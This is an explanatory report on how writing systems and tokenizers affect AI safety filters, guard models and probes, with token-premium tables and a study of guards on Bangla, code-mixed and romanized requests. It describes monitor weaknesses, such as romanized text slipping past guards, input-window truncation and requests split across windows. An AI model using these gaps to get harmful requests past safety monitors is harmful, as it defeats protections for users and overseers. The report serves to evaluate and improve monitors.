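# How Scripts and Tokenization Affect Safety Filters and Monitors for Language Models

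## What tokens are and what safety monitors read

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. These pieces, called tokens, can be words, parts of words, single characters or single bytes. A tokenizer splits every text into tokens, and the model works only with those tokens. Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model and don't change it afterward. Companies that offer these models to the public usually also run safety monitors, which are programs that do things like flag a request for help with a cyberattack or stop a harmful answer. Nearly all of these monitors also work on tokens, or on numbers that a model computes from tokens.

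A common English word is usually one token, but a word of Amharic, written in the Ethiopic script, may be split into single-byte tokens, none of which represents a whole letter. Developers who tested a monitor mostly on English therefore know little about its error rates in Amharic. If the rates differ between the two languages, the cause is hard to identify, because the language, script, tokenization and amount of training text all differ.

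### From characters to vectors

*UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) follows two Serbian words, Град градила ("the city was built"), through the tokenizer of Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A computer stores each of the eleven letters and the space between the words as a number, called a code point. The Unicode standard assigns these numbers to characters. The capital Г is number 1043, written U+0413 in hexadecimal notation.

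According to the Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, a chapter of the Unicode Standard, letters of different scripts are distinct characters even when they match in sound or shape. The Cyrillic р and а in Град look like the Latin letters p and a but have their own code points. A reader may also see several code points as one character, such as a consonant with an attached vowel sign in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi.

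Files and networks carry bytes, numbers from 0 to 255, so another rule has to convert code points into bytes. On 98.5% of websites that rule is UTF-8, an internet standard set out in *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003). Unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation take one byte each. Code points from U+0080 to U+07FF, which include Greek, Cyrillic, Hebrew and Arabic, take two. Devanagari, Thai, Ethiopic, Korean and most Chinese characters take three, and most emoji take four. Two-byte characters such as Г follow the pattern 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx, where the x's hold the code point in binary. The code point for Г is 1043, or 10000010011 in binary, so its bytes are 11010000 10010011, or D0 93 in hexadecimal.

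The whole phrase is 23 bytes, two for each letter and one for the space. Qwen3's tokenizer groups them into five tokens: Г, рад, a space plus г, рад again, and ила. It splits both words after the first letter, where no Serbian speaker would divide them.

Each token has a number in the tokenizer's vocabulary, which picks out one row, or vector, in a large table of learned values. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B, a later model of the same family, has 248,077 vocabulary entries in use, each with a vector of 5,120 numbers. The model's layers turn the five vectors of the Serbian phrase into new vectors, called hidden states or activations. At each position, the final layer produces a probability for every token that could come next.

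### Byte-pair encoding and byte fallback

Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by counting, usually with byte-pair encoding, originally a data compression method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to words. The paper's toy corpus contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The procedure splits every word into letters and adds an end-of-word marker, here a dot. It then counts all pairs of neighbouring symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and counts again.

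| Round | Pair fused | New symbol | Times the pair occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | es | 9 |
| 2 | es + t | est | 9 |
| 3 | est + · | est· | 9 |
| 4 | l + o | lo | 7 |

Some rounds have ties, which the published code breaks by choosing the pair it encountered first. A fifth round merges "lo" and "w" into "low". To tokenize new text, the tokenizer splits it into letters and applies the merges in the same order. "Lowest" never occurred in the corpus, but it becomes two tokens, "low" and "est·". "Lower" occurred only twice, and after five merges it is still four tokens, "low", "e", "r" and the dot. Merges go to the most frequent pairs, and in a real tokenizer all languages share a fixed number of merges. Some tokenizers use other statistics, such as the likelihood of the training text, but Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* that these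 methods also favour frequent forms and capture low-resource languages poorly.

The toy tokenizer cannot represent a Cyrillic letter, since its alphabet contains only the characters in its corpus. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced GPT-2, solved this problem by starting from the 256 possible bytes. An alphabet of all Unicode characters would have needed more than 130,000 entries before the first merge. Any text is a sequence of bytes, so a byte-level vocabulary can represent all of it. Qwen, Llama 3 and OpenAI's later models use the same design. Llama 2 and Gemma keep characters as their alphabet and use bytes for any character outside it, which is called byte fallback. According to *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), the alphabet usually includes enough characters to cover about 99.95% of the training text. *Training and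 Evaluation of a Multilingual Tokenizer for GPT-SW3* (2023) reports using 99.99%. At 99.95%, a script that makes up fewer than one in 2,000 characters of the training text can be left out of the alphabet entirely.

Both designs split characters that their vocabularies don't cover into pieces. Firestone and colleagues show this with the opening of the *Rigveda*, अग्निमीळे, under an OpenAI tokenizer. Its nine code points become 27 bytes, which the tokenizer groups into twelve tokens. The token E0 A4 appears at the start of three different letters and represents no character on its own.

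How often this happens depends on the tokenizer. Zhang and colleagues tokenized the same public web text with three recent vocabularies and counted the tokens that each hold one byte of a split character.

| Language (script) | Qwen3.8 | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian (Cyrillic) | 0.003% | 0.004% | 0.03% |
| Arabic (Arabic) | 0.2% | 0.1% | 22.5% |
| Thai (Thai) | 0.06% | 13.4% | 0.3% |
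| Hebrew (Hebrew) | 0.2% | 12.3% | 43.9% |
| Amharic (Ethiopic) | 45.1% | 88.3% | 88.7% |

Thai is the same in every column, so the difference between 0.06% and 13.4% comes from what each vocabulary covers. These byte tokens are also common in training. The same paper estimates that Qwen3.8 met a typical one about 19 million times in every trillion training tokens. But each byte appears in a great many characters, so the model has to work out each letter from the neighbouring bytes before it can recognize a word.

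### Three kinds of monitor

A text classifier assigns a label or score to text. The larger ones are guard models, which are language models that developers have retrained to classify conversations. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical guard, which receives a written safety policy and the conversation, then outputs "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" along with a category such as violence or self-harm. A variant outputs a label after every token while the answer is still being generated. A guard has its own tokenizer, which may differ from that of the model it protects, so the two may split the same request into different tokens.

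Logit-level monitors ignore what the text is about and take in only the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens. (A logit is the raw score behind such a probability.) A common quantity is perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicted the text: if every token had a probability of one tenth, the perplexity is 10. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, use entropy instead, the model's uncertainty about the next token:

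H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and about 2.1 when eight tokens are equally likely. One detector, which needs no training, compares the entropy at each token of a user's message with the typical level in the operator's standing instructions. It keeps a running total of the excess and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. Perplexity and entropy are both measured per token, so splitting the same text into different tokens changes the values a monitor averages or adds up.

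A probe takes in activations. In Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper, the simplest version works like this. The model turns a prompt into n tokens, and at a layer near its middle each token j has a hidden state x_j. The probe has learned one weight vector w and one constant b, and it computes

score = σ(b + (1/n) Σ w·x_j),

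where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The model has to compute the hidden states anyway, which makes probes cheap: the best ones in that paper matched large language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google has put probes into service in Gemini. The price is dependence on one model. As *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) points out, a probe cannot screen a message before the model has processed it, nor protect a model whose internals are out of reach. A guard model can do both.

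### Thresholds, error rates and AUROC

Most of these monitors give each example a score and flag the example if the score is above a threshold that someone has to choose. A monitor's detection rate is the share of harmful examples that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless examples that it flags. The counts below are invented and all use the same threshold.

| Examples | Flagged | Not flagged | Rate |
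|---|---|---|---|
| English, 100 harmful | 90 | 10 | detection 90% |
| English, 1,000 harmless | 20 | 980 | false positives 2% |
| Another script, 100 harmful | 60 | 40 | detection 60% |
| Another script, 1,000 harmless | 1 | 999 | false positives 0.1% |

Developers usually fix the false-positive rate and then measure the detection rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, compares a probe with separate classifiers after setting each to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs. This is a sensible way to compare monitors, but it controls only the average rate across all traffic. For example, a monitor could flag 1% of harmless messages, ten times the target, in a language that makes up 1% of the traffic. If it flagged about 0.09% of harmless messages in other languages, the overall rate would still be 0.1% and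 would not reveal the difference.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a monitor ranks examples, without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. Three of the four possible harmful-harmless pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. In their test, Alshaalan and Rodrigues deliberately chose harmless prompts that were as improbable as the attacks. The AUROC of perplexity fell to within 0.04 of 0.5, so no cut-off could separate the two groups.

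*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) criticizes AUROC for ignoring when a monitor fires, which matters if the aim is to stop an answer before the harm begins. A more basic problem for comparing scripts is that a good AUROC in each script is no evidence that one threshold will work for all of them. In the invented table, the second script's figures are what one would get if every score dropped by the same amount. That drop would not change the order of harmful and harmless examples within the script, so its AUROC would stay the same, but at the shared threshold the monitor misses four times as many harmful requests.

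### Four factors that change together

In monitor testing, a hidden variable is a factor that changes a monitor's reading but that testers neither record nor hold fixed. Token splitting is an obvious candidate. A table of results by language doesn't show how many tokens each prompt was split into, and Alqahtani and colleagues complain that developers often reuse tokenizers with little justification and document them badly. The script can also be hidden, since a row labelled "Hindi" may contain Devanagari, Latin letters or both.

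Four factors usually move together when a test goes from English to another language:

- the language itself, with its words, its grammar and its ways of phrasing a request
- the script, and with it the code points and bytes
- the token splitting, meaning how many pieces a word falls into and whether they carry any meaning
- the amount of training data, both the general text from which a model learned the language and the labelled examples from which a monitor learned what is harmful

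The labelled examples are spread very unevenly across languages. Of the 1.19 million in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 26.6% are in Chinese, 21.9% in English and 2.5% in Thai. The guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but all those outside the thirteen largest together make up only 5.6% of the examples, or about 67,000. Safety data is so scarce in most languages that the team machine-translated existing examples into 15 more languages.

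Suppose testers translate 500 harmful requests from English into Amharic, and a guard's detection rate falls from 90% to 60%. The language has changed, and so has the script, from Latin to Ethiopic. If the guard uses Qwen3.8's vocabulary, the share of tokens that are bytes of split characters has risen from about 0.05% to 45%. The guard has also seen far fewer examples in Amharic. The test measures only the total drop of 30 points, so it can't show how much each of these four differences contributed. Poor translation may also account for some of the drop if it obscures what made a request harmful.

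Adding languages to a benchmark is only limited help in separating the effects of heavy splitting from those of scarce data, because the two are causally linked. Byte-pair encoding merges frequent pairs, so a language with little text gets few merges, and the same language is usually short of training text and safety examples too. Even in a benchmark of thirty languages, the most heavily split languages would still tend to have the least data.

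Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, reviewed research on why models do worse in some languages. They found that the gaps often shrink when researchers equalize text splitting, encoding and exposure to data, and concluded that much of the apparent difficulty comes from design choices. Tokenization is therefore a plausible cause of the gaps, but equalizing several factors at once does not show which of them mattered. The studies also concern how well models predict and use language, not whether monitors catch harmful requests.

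Some comparisons partly isolate the effect of splitting. Comparing Hindi in Devanagari with Hindi in Latin letters holds the language fixed, but the splitting and the amount of training data change along with the script. Comparing Qwen3.8 and MiniCPM5-2B on the same Hebrew text holds both language and script fixed while the share of byte tokens rises from 0.2% in the first to 44% in the second, but the two models also differ in size and training. To isolate the splitting, testers have to give one model the same characters split in different ways, and a translated benchmark contains no such pair.

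## Why some scripts break into more tokens

A language's token premium is the number of tokens a text takes in that language divided by the number the same content takes in English. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) measured it for 25 combinations of Indian language and script. On o200k_base, the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Hindi needs 1.57 times as many tokens as English, Odia 5.01 times, and Santali in its own Ol Chiki script 13.72 times. The counts come from FLORES-200, a collection of sentences professionally translated into about 200 languages. Earlier work, such as *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), focused mostly on price because companies charge by the token, but monitors work with the same splits.

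### Bytes per character

A Devanagari, Thai or Ethiopic letter takes three bytes, while a basic Latin letter takes one, so a byte-level tokenizer needs two merges to rebuild the letter before it can start combining letters into words. Languages also need different numbers of characters to express the same thing. Burmese takes 3.51 times as many bytes as English for matching content, and Shan, which uses the same script as Burmese, takes 3.94 times as many, according to figures cited in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025).

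The premium combines this ratio with the number of bytes that fit into a token:

premium = (bytes in the language ÷ bytes in English) × (bytes per English token ÷ bytes per token in the language)

Nepali, which is written in Devanagari, has a premium of 1.62 on o200k_base. On that tokenizer, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, counted 4.95 bytes per English token and 7.84 per Nepali token. Together with the premium, these counts imply that Nepali takes about 2.6 times as many bytes as English, a ratio that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. GPT-2's tokenizer averages only 1.66 bytes per Nepali token, so its premium is about 7. With no merges for Nepali, the premium would be about 13.

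The number of bytes per character alone predicts a script's token premium poorly. N'Ko, an alphabet for a group of West African languages, takes two bytes per character, as Cyrillic does, but has a higher premium than Ethiopic, which takes three.

### The share of the vocabulary

A tokenizer's training text contains far more of some languages than others, so the more common languages get many more merges. Lee, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *Equity with Efficiency*, trained tokenizers on a million sentences in eleven languages, in roughly the proportions found on the web. The sample had 604,793 English sentences, 115,159 Thai, 1,253 Khmer and 236 Lao. A pair of symbols that appears once in every Lao sentence occurs 236 times, so it is merged later than a pair that appears in one of every hundred English sentences, which occurs about 6,000 times.

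Many characters have no token of their own. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) reports that, of the 61,440 possible three-byte characters, 195 are in GPT-2's vocabulary, 1,056 in GPT-4's and 4,561 in GPT-4o's.

How a tokenizer's vocabulary is divided among scripts can affect token counts more than how a script is encoded. The premiums below are from Arimbur and colleagues. Sarvam AI built the model Sarvam-30B for Indian languages.

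| Language (script) | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali (Bengali) | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Urdu (Arabic) | 4.36 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| Odia (Odia) | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki) | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |
| Mizo (Latin) | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.78 |

Bengali and Odia are related languages, and both scripts take three bytes per character, but GPT-4o's tokenizer uses almost three times as many tokens for Odia. Sarvam's tokenizer uses similar numbers for the two. OpenAI's move from a vocabulary of 100,000 entries to one of 200,000 cut Hindi's token count relative to English by two thirds but did not reduce Santali's.

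A larger vocabulary helps a script only if some of the new entries cover it. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) compared eleven tokenizers on African languages. Google's Gemma 4 has a larger vocabulary than Qwen 3 (262,000 entries against 152,000), but its figure for N'Ko is higher (8.7 against 6.0). Between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, Meta enlarged the vocabulary from 128,000 to about 200,000 entries and trained on ten times as much multilingual text. The average figure for the two Ethiopic-script languages fell from 9.3 to 3.2.

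Languages written in Latin script can also have high premiums. Mizo stays near 1.8 even on Sarvam's tokenizer. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) used programming lessons in five languages and found that Yoruba had the highest premium on GPT-4o's tokenizer, at 2.37, compared with 1.56 for Bengali. Yoruba uses Latin letters with many accents and dots, and little Yoruba text is available on the web.

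The same effect determines whether romanization reduces the number of tokens. Arimbur and colleagues compared about 10,000 strings in each of twelve South Asian languages with versions that native speakers had typed in Latin letters. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the Latin version of a Malayalam string needs a quarter as many tokens as the original. GPT-4o's tokenizer needs the same number for both, and Sarvam-30B's needs 15% more for the Latin version. So in a test that compares native script with romanized text, the romanized text can be split into more tokens, fewer, or about the same number, depending on the monitor's tokenizer.

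Unequal training data explains only part of the difference in token counts between languages. Arnett and colleagues trained about 7,000 single-language tokenizers covering 97 languages. Even with equal amounts of text and equal vocabulary sizes, the number of tokens for the same content varied widely. For seven languages with high counts, they also tried training on translations of the same text, which changed the counts by only about 1%. One predictor of the count was how many spaces a language uses, because standard tokenizers cannot merge across a space.

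### Words cut at their vowel signs

Most tokenizers first split text into chunks of roughly one word each, then merge only within each chunk. The first step, called pre-tokenization, keeps a phrase like "the cat" from becoming a single token. GPT-2's rule defines a word as an unbroken run of letters. This works for English but not for most scripts of South and Southeast Asia. These scripts are abugidas, in which each consonant letter has a built-in vowel that the writer changes by attaching a sign. Unicode classifies most of these vowel signs as combining marks, not letters, so GPT-2's rule splits words at them.

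Consider नेपाली (nepālī), the word for "Nepali" in both Hindi and Nepali. It has six code points:

| Code point | Sound | Unicode class |
|---|---|---|
| U+0928 | na | letter |
| U+0947 | e | mark |
| U+092A | pa | letter |
| U+093E | ā | mark |
| U+0932 | la | letter |
| U+0940 | ī | mark |

GPT-2's rule splits text between letters and marks, so it cuts the word into six one-character chunks. Merges can't cross chunk boundaries, so the word takes at least six tokens, however much Hindi the training text contains. A rule that accepts both letters and marks keeps the word in one chunk, which can become one token. Llama 3 and Qwen3 use a variant of GPT-2's rule that lets a chunk begin with one non-letter. A vowel sign can then end up with the consonant after it instead of the one it belongs to, and the word splits into four chunks: na, e-pa, ā-la and ī.

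Regmi and colleagues noticed the problem while building a tokenizer for English and Nepali that needed about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word. They suspected a shortage of data, but adding more Nepali text didn't change the count. In a later experiment, they raised the Nepali share of the training text from 5% to 95%. The count fell from 4.84 to 4.76 tokens per word under GPT-2's rule, and from 1.97 to 1.47 under the corrected rule. The lowest possible value under GPT-2's rule is 4.67, the number of chunks per word, which anyone can compute without training a tokenizer.

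They also counted chunks in 26 languages. All 17 abugidas in the set broke into more chunks than under the corrected rule, from 1.47 times as many for Tibetan to 9.02 times as many for Thai. Thai's ratio is so high partly because Thai has no spaces between words, so the corrected rule leaves whole phrases uncut. Latin, Cyrillic, Korean and Chinese text was unaffected. Ordinary Arabic and Hebrew barely changed, since writers usually leave out the vowel marks, but sample sentences with the marks included broke into more than six times as many chunks. Ethiopic is unaffected because Unicode encodes each combination of consonant and vowel as one letter, so its high premiums must come from the vocabulary.

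Velayuthan and Sarveswaran had described the same fault for Tamil, Sinhala and Hindi in *Egalitarian Language Representation in Language Models* (2024), and OpenAI's o200k_base already uses a corrected rule. The old rule is still common. Regmi and colleagues found it in 63.3% of the most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and those models made up 72.5% of the downloads. These figures don't measure harm, since many of the models may only ever process English. The rule also varies within the Qwen family, where Qwen3-0.6B has the old version and Qwen3.5-9B has the corrected one.

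### Tokens per word and tokens per text

Somide compares African languages with English by dividing each language's fertility, or average number of tokens per word, by that of English. With o200k_base, this ratio averages about 1.8 for the languages in Latin script and 7.1 for the two in Ethiopic script (Amharic and Tigrinya). For N'Ko it is 8.9, based on 10.87 tokens per N'Ko word and 1.22 per English word. These ratios are not quite token premiums as defined above, because they compare tokens per word.

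The two measures agree only if both versions of a text have the same number of words, and Amharic uses fewer words than English to say the same thing. Its fertility ratio on o200k_base is 7.36, but Churchill and Skiena compared whole sentences from the same collection and got 5.91. The difference suggests that the Amharic translations have about four fifths as many words as the English originals. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, divided total tokens for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and got 6.76. All three ratios are large, but a difference of one or two points between studies may come from how the ratio is defined or which text is used.

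Fertility is still the right measure of how much text fits into a monitor. A classifier that uses o200k_base and accepts at most 512 tokens can take in about 420 words of English but only about 47 words of N'Ko, and anything harmful after that point is cut off. A probe that averages over token positions has about nine times as many positions per word in N'Ko as in English.

### Unknown-token collapse

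A low token count can also mean that the tokenizer has discarded the text. Some tokenizers cannot fall back on bytes and use a single "unknown" token for everything outside their vocabulary. Some of these replace a whole word or run of characters with one such token, which lowers the count. Câmara calls this unknown-token collapse. The tokenizer of Tucano, a Brazilian model for Portuguese, replaced up to half of the text in non-Latin scripts this way, and Câmara excluded those results from the comparison.

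Churchill and Skiena did not make this correction, and some of their results seem to need it. They report a premium of 0.29 for simplified Chinese on the tokenizer of T5, an older Google model, and suggest that its vocabulary must include many Chinese characters. But they count only ten three-byte characters in that vocabulary, and nearly all common Chinese characters take three bytes, so T5's tokenizer cannot represent the text. Their figures of 0.49 for Shan and 0.71 for Amharic on multilingual BERT, another older Google model, probably have the same cause.

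For a safety classifier, text collapsing into unknown tokens would be worse than heavy splitting. A word split into single bytes is hard to read but keeps all its information. After a collapse, a harmful request and a harmless one can become the same sequence of unknown tokens, and no amount of training would let the classifier tell them apart. This loss can be measured by converting text to tokens and back, then counting the missing characters. When Regmi and colleagues did this with Nepali, most tokenizers lost nothing, and the one for Meta's translation model NLLB-200 lost 0.20% of the characters.

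### Script or tokenizer

Somide (2026) concludes that script matters more than tokenizer choice for the languages with the highest premiums, while Lee and colleagues (2026) conclude that tokenizer choice is the main factor and that script has no significant effect. Both papers use FLORES sentences, but they compare different languages and, more importantly, different kinds of tokenizer.

Somide's eleven tokenizers all come from released models, and their developers chose the training text. The languages are African, in Latin, Ethiopic and N'Ko script. Lee and colleagues trained four designs themselves, on data from the same source, for languages used in Southeast Asia. They chose two of the designs because their inventors had built them to treat languages more equally. These are the average premiums for four Latin-script languages (Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog and Vietnamese) and five in abugidas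 (Burmese, Khmer, Lao, Tamil and Thai):

| Design | Latin script | Abugidas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary byte-pair encoding | 1.30 | 2.18 |
| Parity-aware byte-pair encoding | 1.26 | 1.22 |
| MYTE (codes for parts of words) | 1.19 | 1.32 |
| Byte Latent Transformer | 2.36 | 3.38 |

With ordinary byte-pair encoding, which most of Somide's models use, the abugida languages need 1.68 times as many tokens as the Latin-script ones. (The paper at one point gives 1.68 as the ratio relative to English, but that ratio is 2.18.) The gap almost disappears in the two designs meant to remove it, so any average over all four will make script look less important and tokenizer choice more important.

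The statistical evidence is also stronger for tokenizer choice than for script. Lee and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which estimates how much of the variation is associated with each factor. Tokenizer choice was highly significant (p < 0.001) and script was not significant (p = 0.090). But they tested every language with all four tokenizer designs, so the analysis compares tokenizers within each language, whereas it compares scripts between a group of four languages and a group of five. With so few languages, a p-value of 0.090 is weak evidence that script has no effect.

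Somide's claim holds better for N'Ko than for Ethiopic. All of the eleven tokenizers except Qwen 3's have N'Ko figures between 8.6 and 8.9. If nearly every vocabulary lacks a script, changing the tokenizer makes little difference, so the script looks like the cause. For Amharic, the figures range from 2.5 on Gemma 4 to 9.7 on GPT-4's tokenizer, a factor of about four, which is as large as the gap between Ethiopic and Latin script on o200k_base.

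The two papers mostly agree on the facts. Script has a large effect on token count when the tokenizer's vocabulary doesn't cover it and a small effect when it does. Labeling a prompt "Amharic" or "Ethiopic script" is therefore not enough to describe how heavily it is split, so people testing monitors also have to name the tokenizer and report the token count.

### Redesigned tokenizers

*Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) changes how the tokenizer chooses each merge. At each step, the procedure measures how many tokens each language needs for the same translated sentences, picks the language that needs the most, and merges the most frequent pair in that language's text. The new merge applies to all languages. This reduced inequality between languages, measured by the Gini coefficient (0 when all languages need the same number of tokens), by up to 89%,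 with no systematic loss in the performance of models trained with the resulting tokenizers.

Lee and colleagues got a similar reduction, from 0.220 to 0.028, at a vocabulary of 90,000 entries, but their training text, which is mostly English, took about 14% more tokens. Equality between languages got slightly worse as they enlarged the vocabulary, because the procedure helps only the worst-off language and doesn't stop English from gaining more than the rest. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared 54 tokenizers and found that their ranking changes from language to language, so there may be no single best design.

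Arnett and colleagues also trained tokenizers that can merge across spaces, so that a common phrase can become one token. These tokenizers needed fewer tokens on average, and the differences between languages were smaller at every vocabulary size. Giving each language its own vocabulary size also reduced the differences, but giving them all the same larger size did not.

In scripts without spaces, such as Thai, a whole sentence can end up as one chunk. To prevent this, *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) limits chunks in such scripts to three Chinese or Japanese characters, or six letters with their marks. *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) separates the scripts within a text, then cuts the unspaced ones into single letters, each with its marks.

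**Keeping vowel signs attached.** Regmi and colleagues trained pairs of tokenizers that differed only in that one used GPT-2's rule and the other accepted vowel signs and other marks as part of a word. Half of the training text was in the language tested and half was in English.

| Language | Tokens per word, letters only | Tokens per word, letters and marks |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.36 | 1.32 |
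| Bengali | 4.73 | 1.50 |
| Nepali | 4.78 | 1.58 |
| Tamil | 6.85 | 1.77 |
| Malayalam | 7.48 | 2.11 |

English tokenization got 1.6% to 2.4% worse because whole words in the other language took vocabulary entries that English would have had. The gains would be smaller in a general-purpose tokenizer, where no Indian language makes up half of the training text. DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer has the corrected rule but still uses 4.29 tokens per Nepali word, which Regmi and colleagues attribute to a lack of Devanagari in its training text.

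The corrected rule also doesn't guarantee that a vowel sign stays with its consonant, since the merges may still leave a token boundary between them. *Type-Driven Tokenization for Brahmic Scripts* (2026) proposes to forbid every such boundary. This takes some engineering, because the widely used library SentencePiece lets developers require splits at chosen places but not forbid them.

**Reading bytes.** A model that reads bytes directly needs no vocabulary of word pieces and has no unknown tokens. But its premium is the ratio of bytes, which is 3.51 for Burmese and would be about 2.6 for Nepali, well above Nepali's 1.62 with o200k_base.

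The Byte Latent Transformer groups bytes into patches to shorten the sequence, starting a new patch wherever a small model's prediction of the next byte is uncertain. In tests by Lee and colleagues, it was about as unequal as ordinary byte-pair encoding, with a Gini coefficient of 0.212, and its average premium was higher, at 2.87 against 1.73. They suspect that the small model was trained on too little text in non-Latin scripts, which would make this another effect of the shortage of data. MYTE replaces the standard byte codes with shorter ones for common parts of words in each language. It lowered the average premium to 1.23, but it turned the same training text into 269 billion tokens, compared with 72 billion for ordinary byte-pair encoding.

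All of these designs require training a new model, or at least a new input layer, because each token has its own learned vector. Churchill and Skiena tried to avoid this by adding tokens for missing characters to an already trained model, Llama 3.2 1B, and estimating each new token's vector from the pieces it replaced. In twelve low-resource languages, the model's last hidden states were often similar before and after the change.

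## Text classifiers given the same request in different scripts

Guard models come in two main designs. One uses an encoder, a language model that computes a vector for every token but writes no text. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, built a guard of this kind for 100 languages. It puts a special token in front of the prompt. Every layer mixes information between positions, so the final vector of that token can summarize the whole prompt. A small network, the classification head, turns the vector into one score for each label, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

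p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) ÷ (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

With scores of 1.2 for unsafe and 0.2 for safe, the probability of unsafe is 0.73, so a guard with a threshold of 0.5 flags the prompt.

In the other design, the classifier generates its classification as text. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) retrained general-purpose models, including Qwen2.5-7B, to fill in a short form with lines such as "Harmful request: yes". The probability of "yes" on that line can serve as the score.

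In both designs, script changes the guard's input from the first step. The Bangla word বিক্রেতা ("seller") and its romanized form "bikreta" share no letters and therefore no tokens, so the guard starts from two unrelated sets of vectors. If developers train it on examples in Bangla script, what it learns carries over to romanized text only if its higher layers already treat the two spellings as the same word. That depends largely on how much Bangla text in each script the underlying model was trained on before it was trained as a guard.

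### The input window

Heavy splitting also limits how much of a message fits in the guard's input window, the largest number of tokens it accepts, and operators may cut off the rest. CREST's window is 512 tokens. At a premium of 7.1, roughly the figure for Amharic and Tigrinya on o200k_base, that window holds the content of about 72 English tokens (512 ÷ 7.1). CREST uses a different tokenizer, so its limit for Amharic may be less severe. Kumar and colleagues trained PolyGuard on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, which at the same premium hold the content of about 1,150 English tokens, enough for most chat messages.

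Published scores can hide this problem. Bansal and Mishra removed every example longer than 512 tokens from CREST's training and test data, so its scores cover only texts within that limit. This removed up to 3% of the examples in a few languages and more in heavily fragmented ones. An operator can't discard long messages. They can split them into consecutive windows and run the guard on each, but the number of passes grows with the tokenization premium, and a request that falls across two windows may look harmless in both.

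### One request in three written forms

Bangla, also called Bengali, has about 250 million speakers. Online, they write it in its own script, in Latin letters, or mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) compared guards on the same requests in all these forms. They collected 10,245 prompts from five safety datasets and a set of product reviews, and labelled each one safe, offensive, harmful or severe. "Offensive" means insulting or hateful without a request for harmful help, and "severe" means a request for high-risk help.

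A language model rewrote every prompt in Latin letters, with instructions to change only the script. For the code-mixed version, a program replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu translations. All versions of a prompt have the same label and belong to the same part of the data, so a guard trained on the corpus is never tested on a request that was in its training data in another script. The test set has 2,049 prompts, 1,351 unsafe and 698 safe.

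The team tested PolyGuard, Meta's Llama Guard 3, and a guard from *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026). The guard from *IndicGuard* was trained on examples in English and ten South Asian languages, including Bangla. PolyGuard's seventeen training languages don't include Bangla.

| | Llama Guard 3 | PolyGuard | IndicGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts passed as safe, Bangla script | 57.3% | 32.7% | 30.3% |
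| Unsafe prompts passed as safe, code-mixed | 60.1% | 35.2% | 32.3% |
| Unsafe prompts passed as safe, romanized | 51.8% | 60.4% | 62.9% |
| Safe prompts flagged, Bangla script | 1.0% | 2.3% | 10.6% |
| Safe prompts flagged, romanized | 19.8% | 5.6% | 4.7% |

Romanization roughly doubles the share of unsafe prompts that PolyGuard and IndicGuard let through. Code-mixing lowers each guard's performance by only two or three points, perhaps because most of the words stay in Bangla script.

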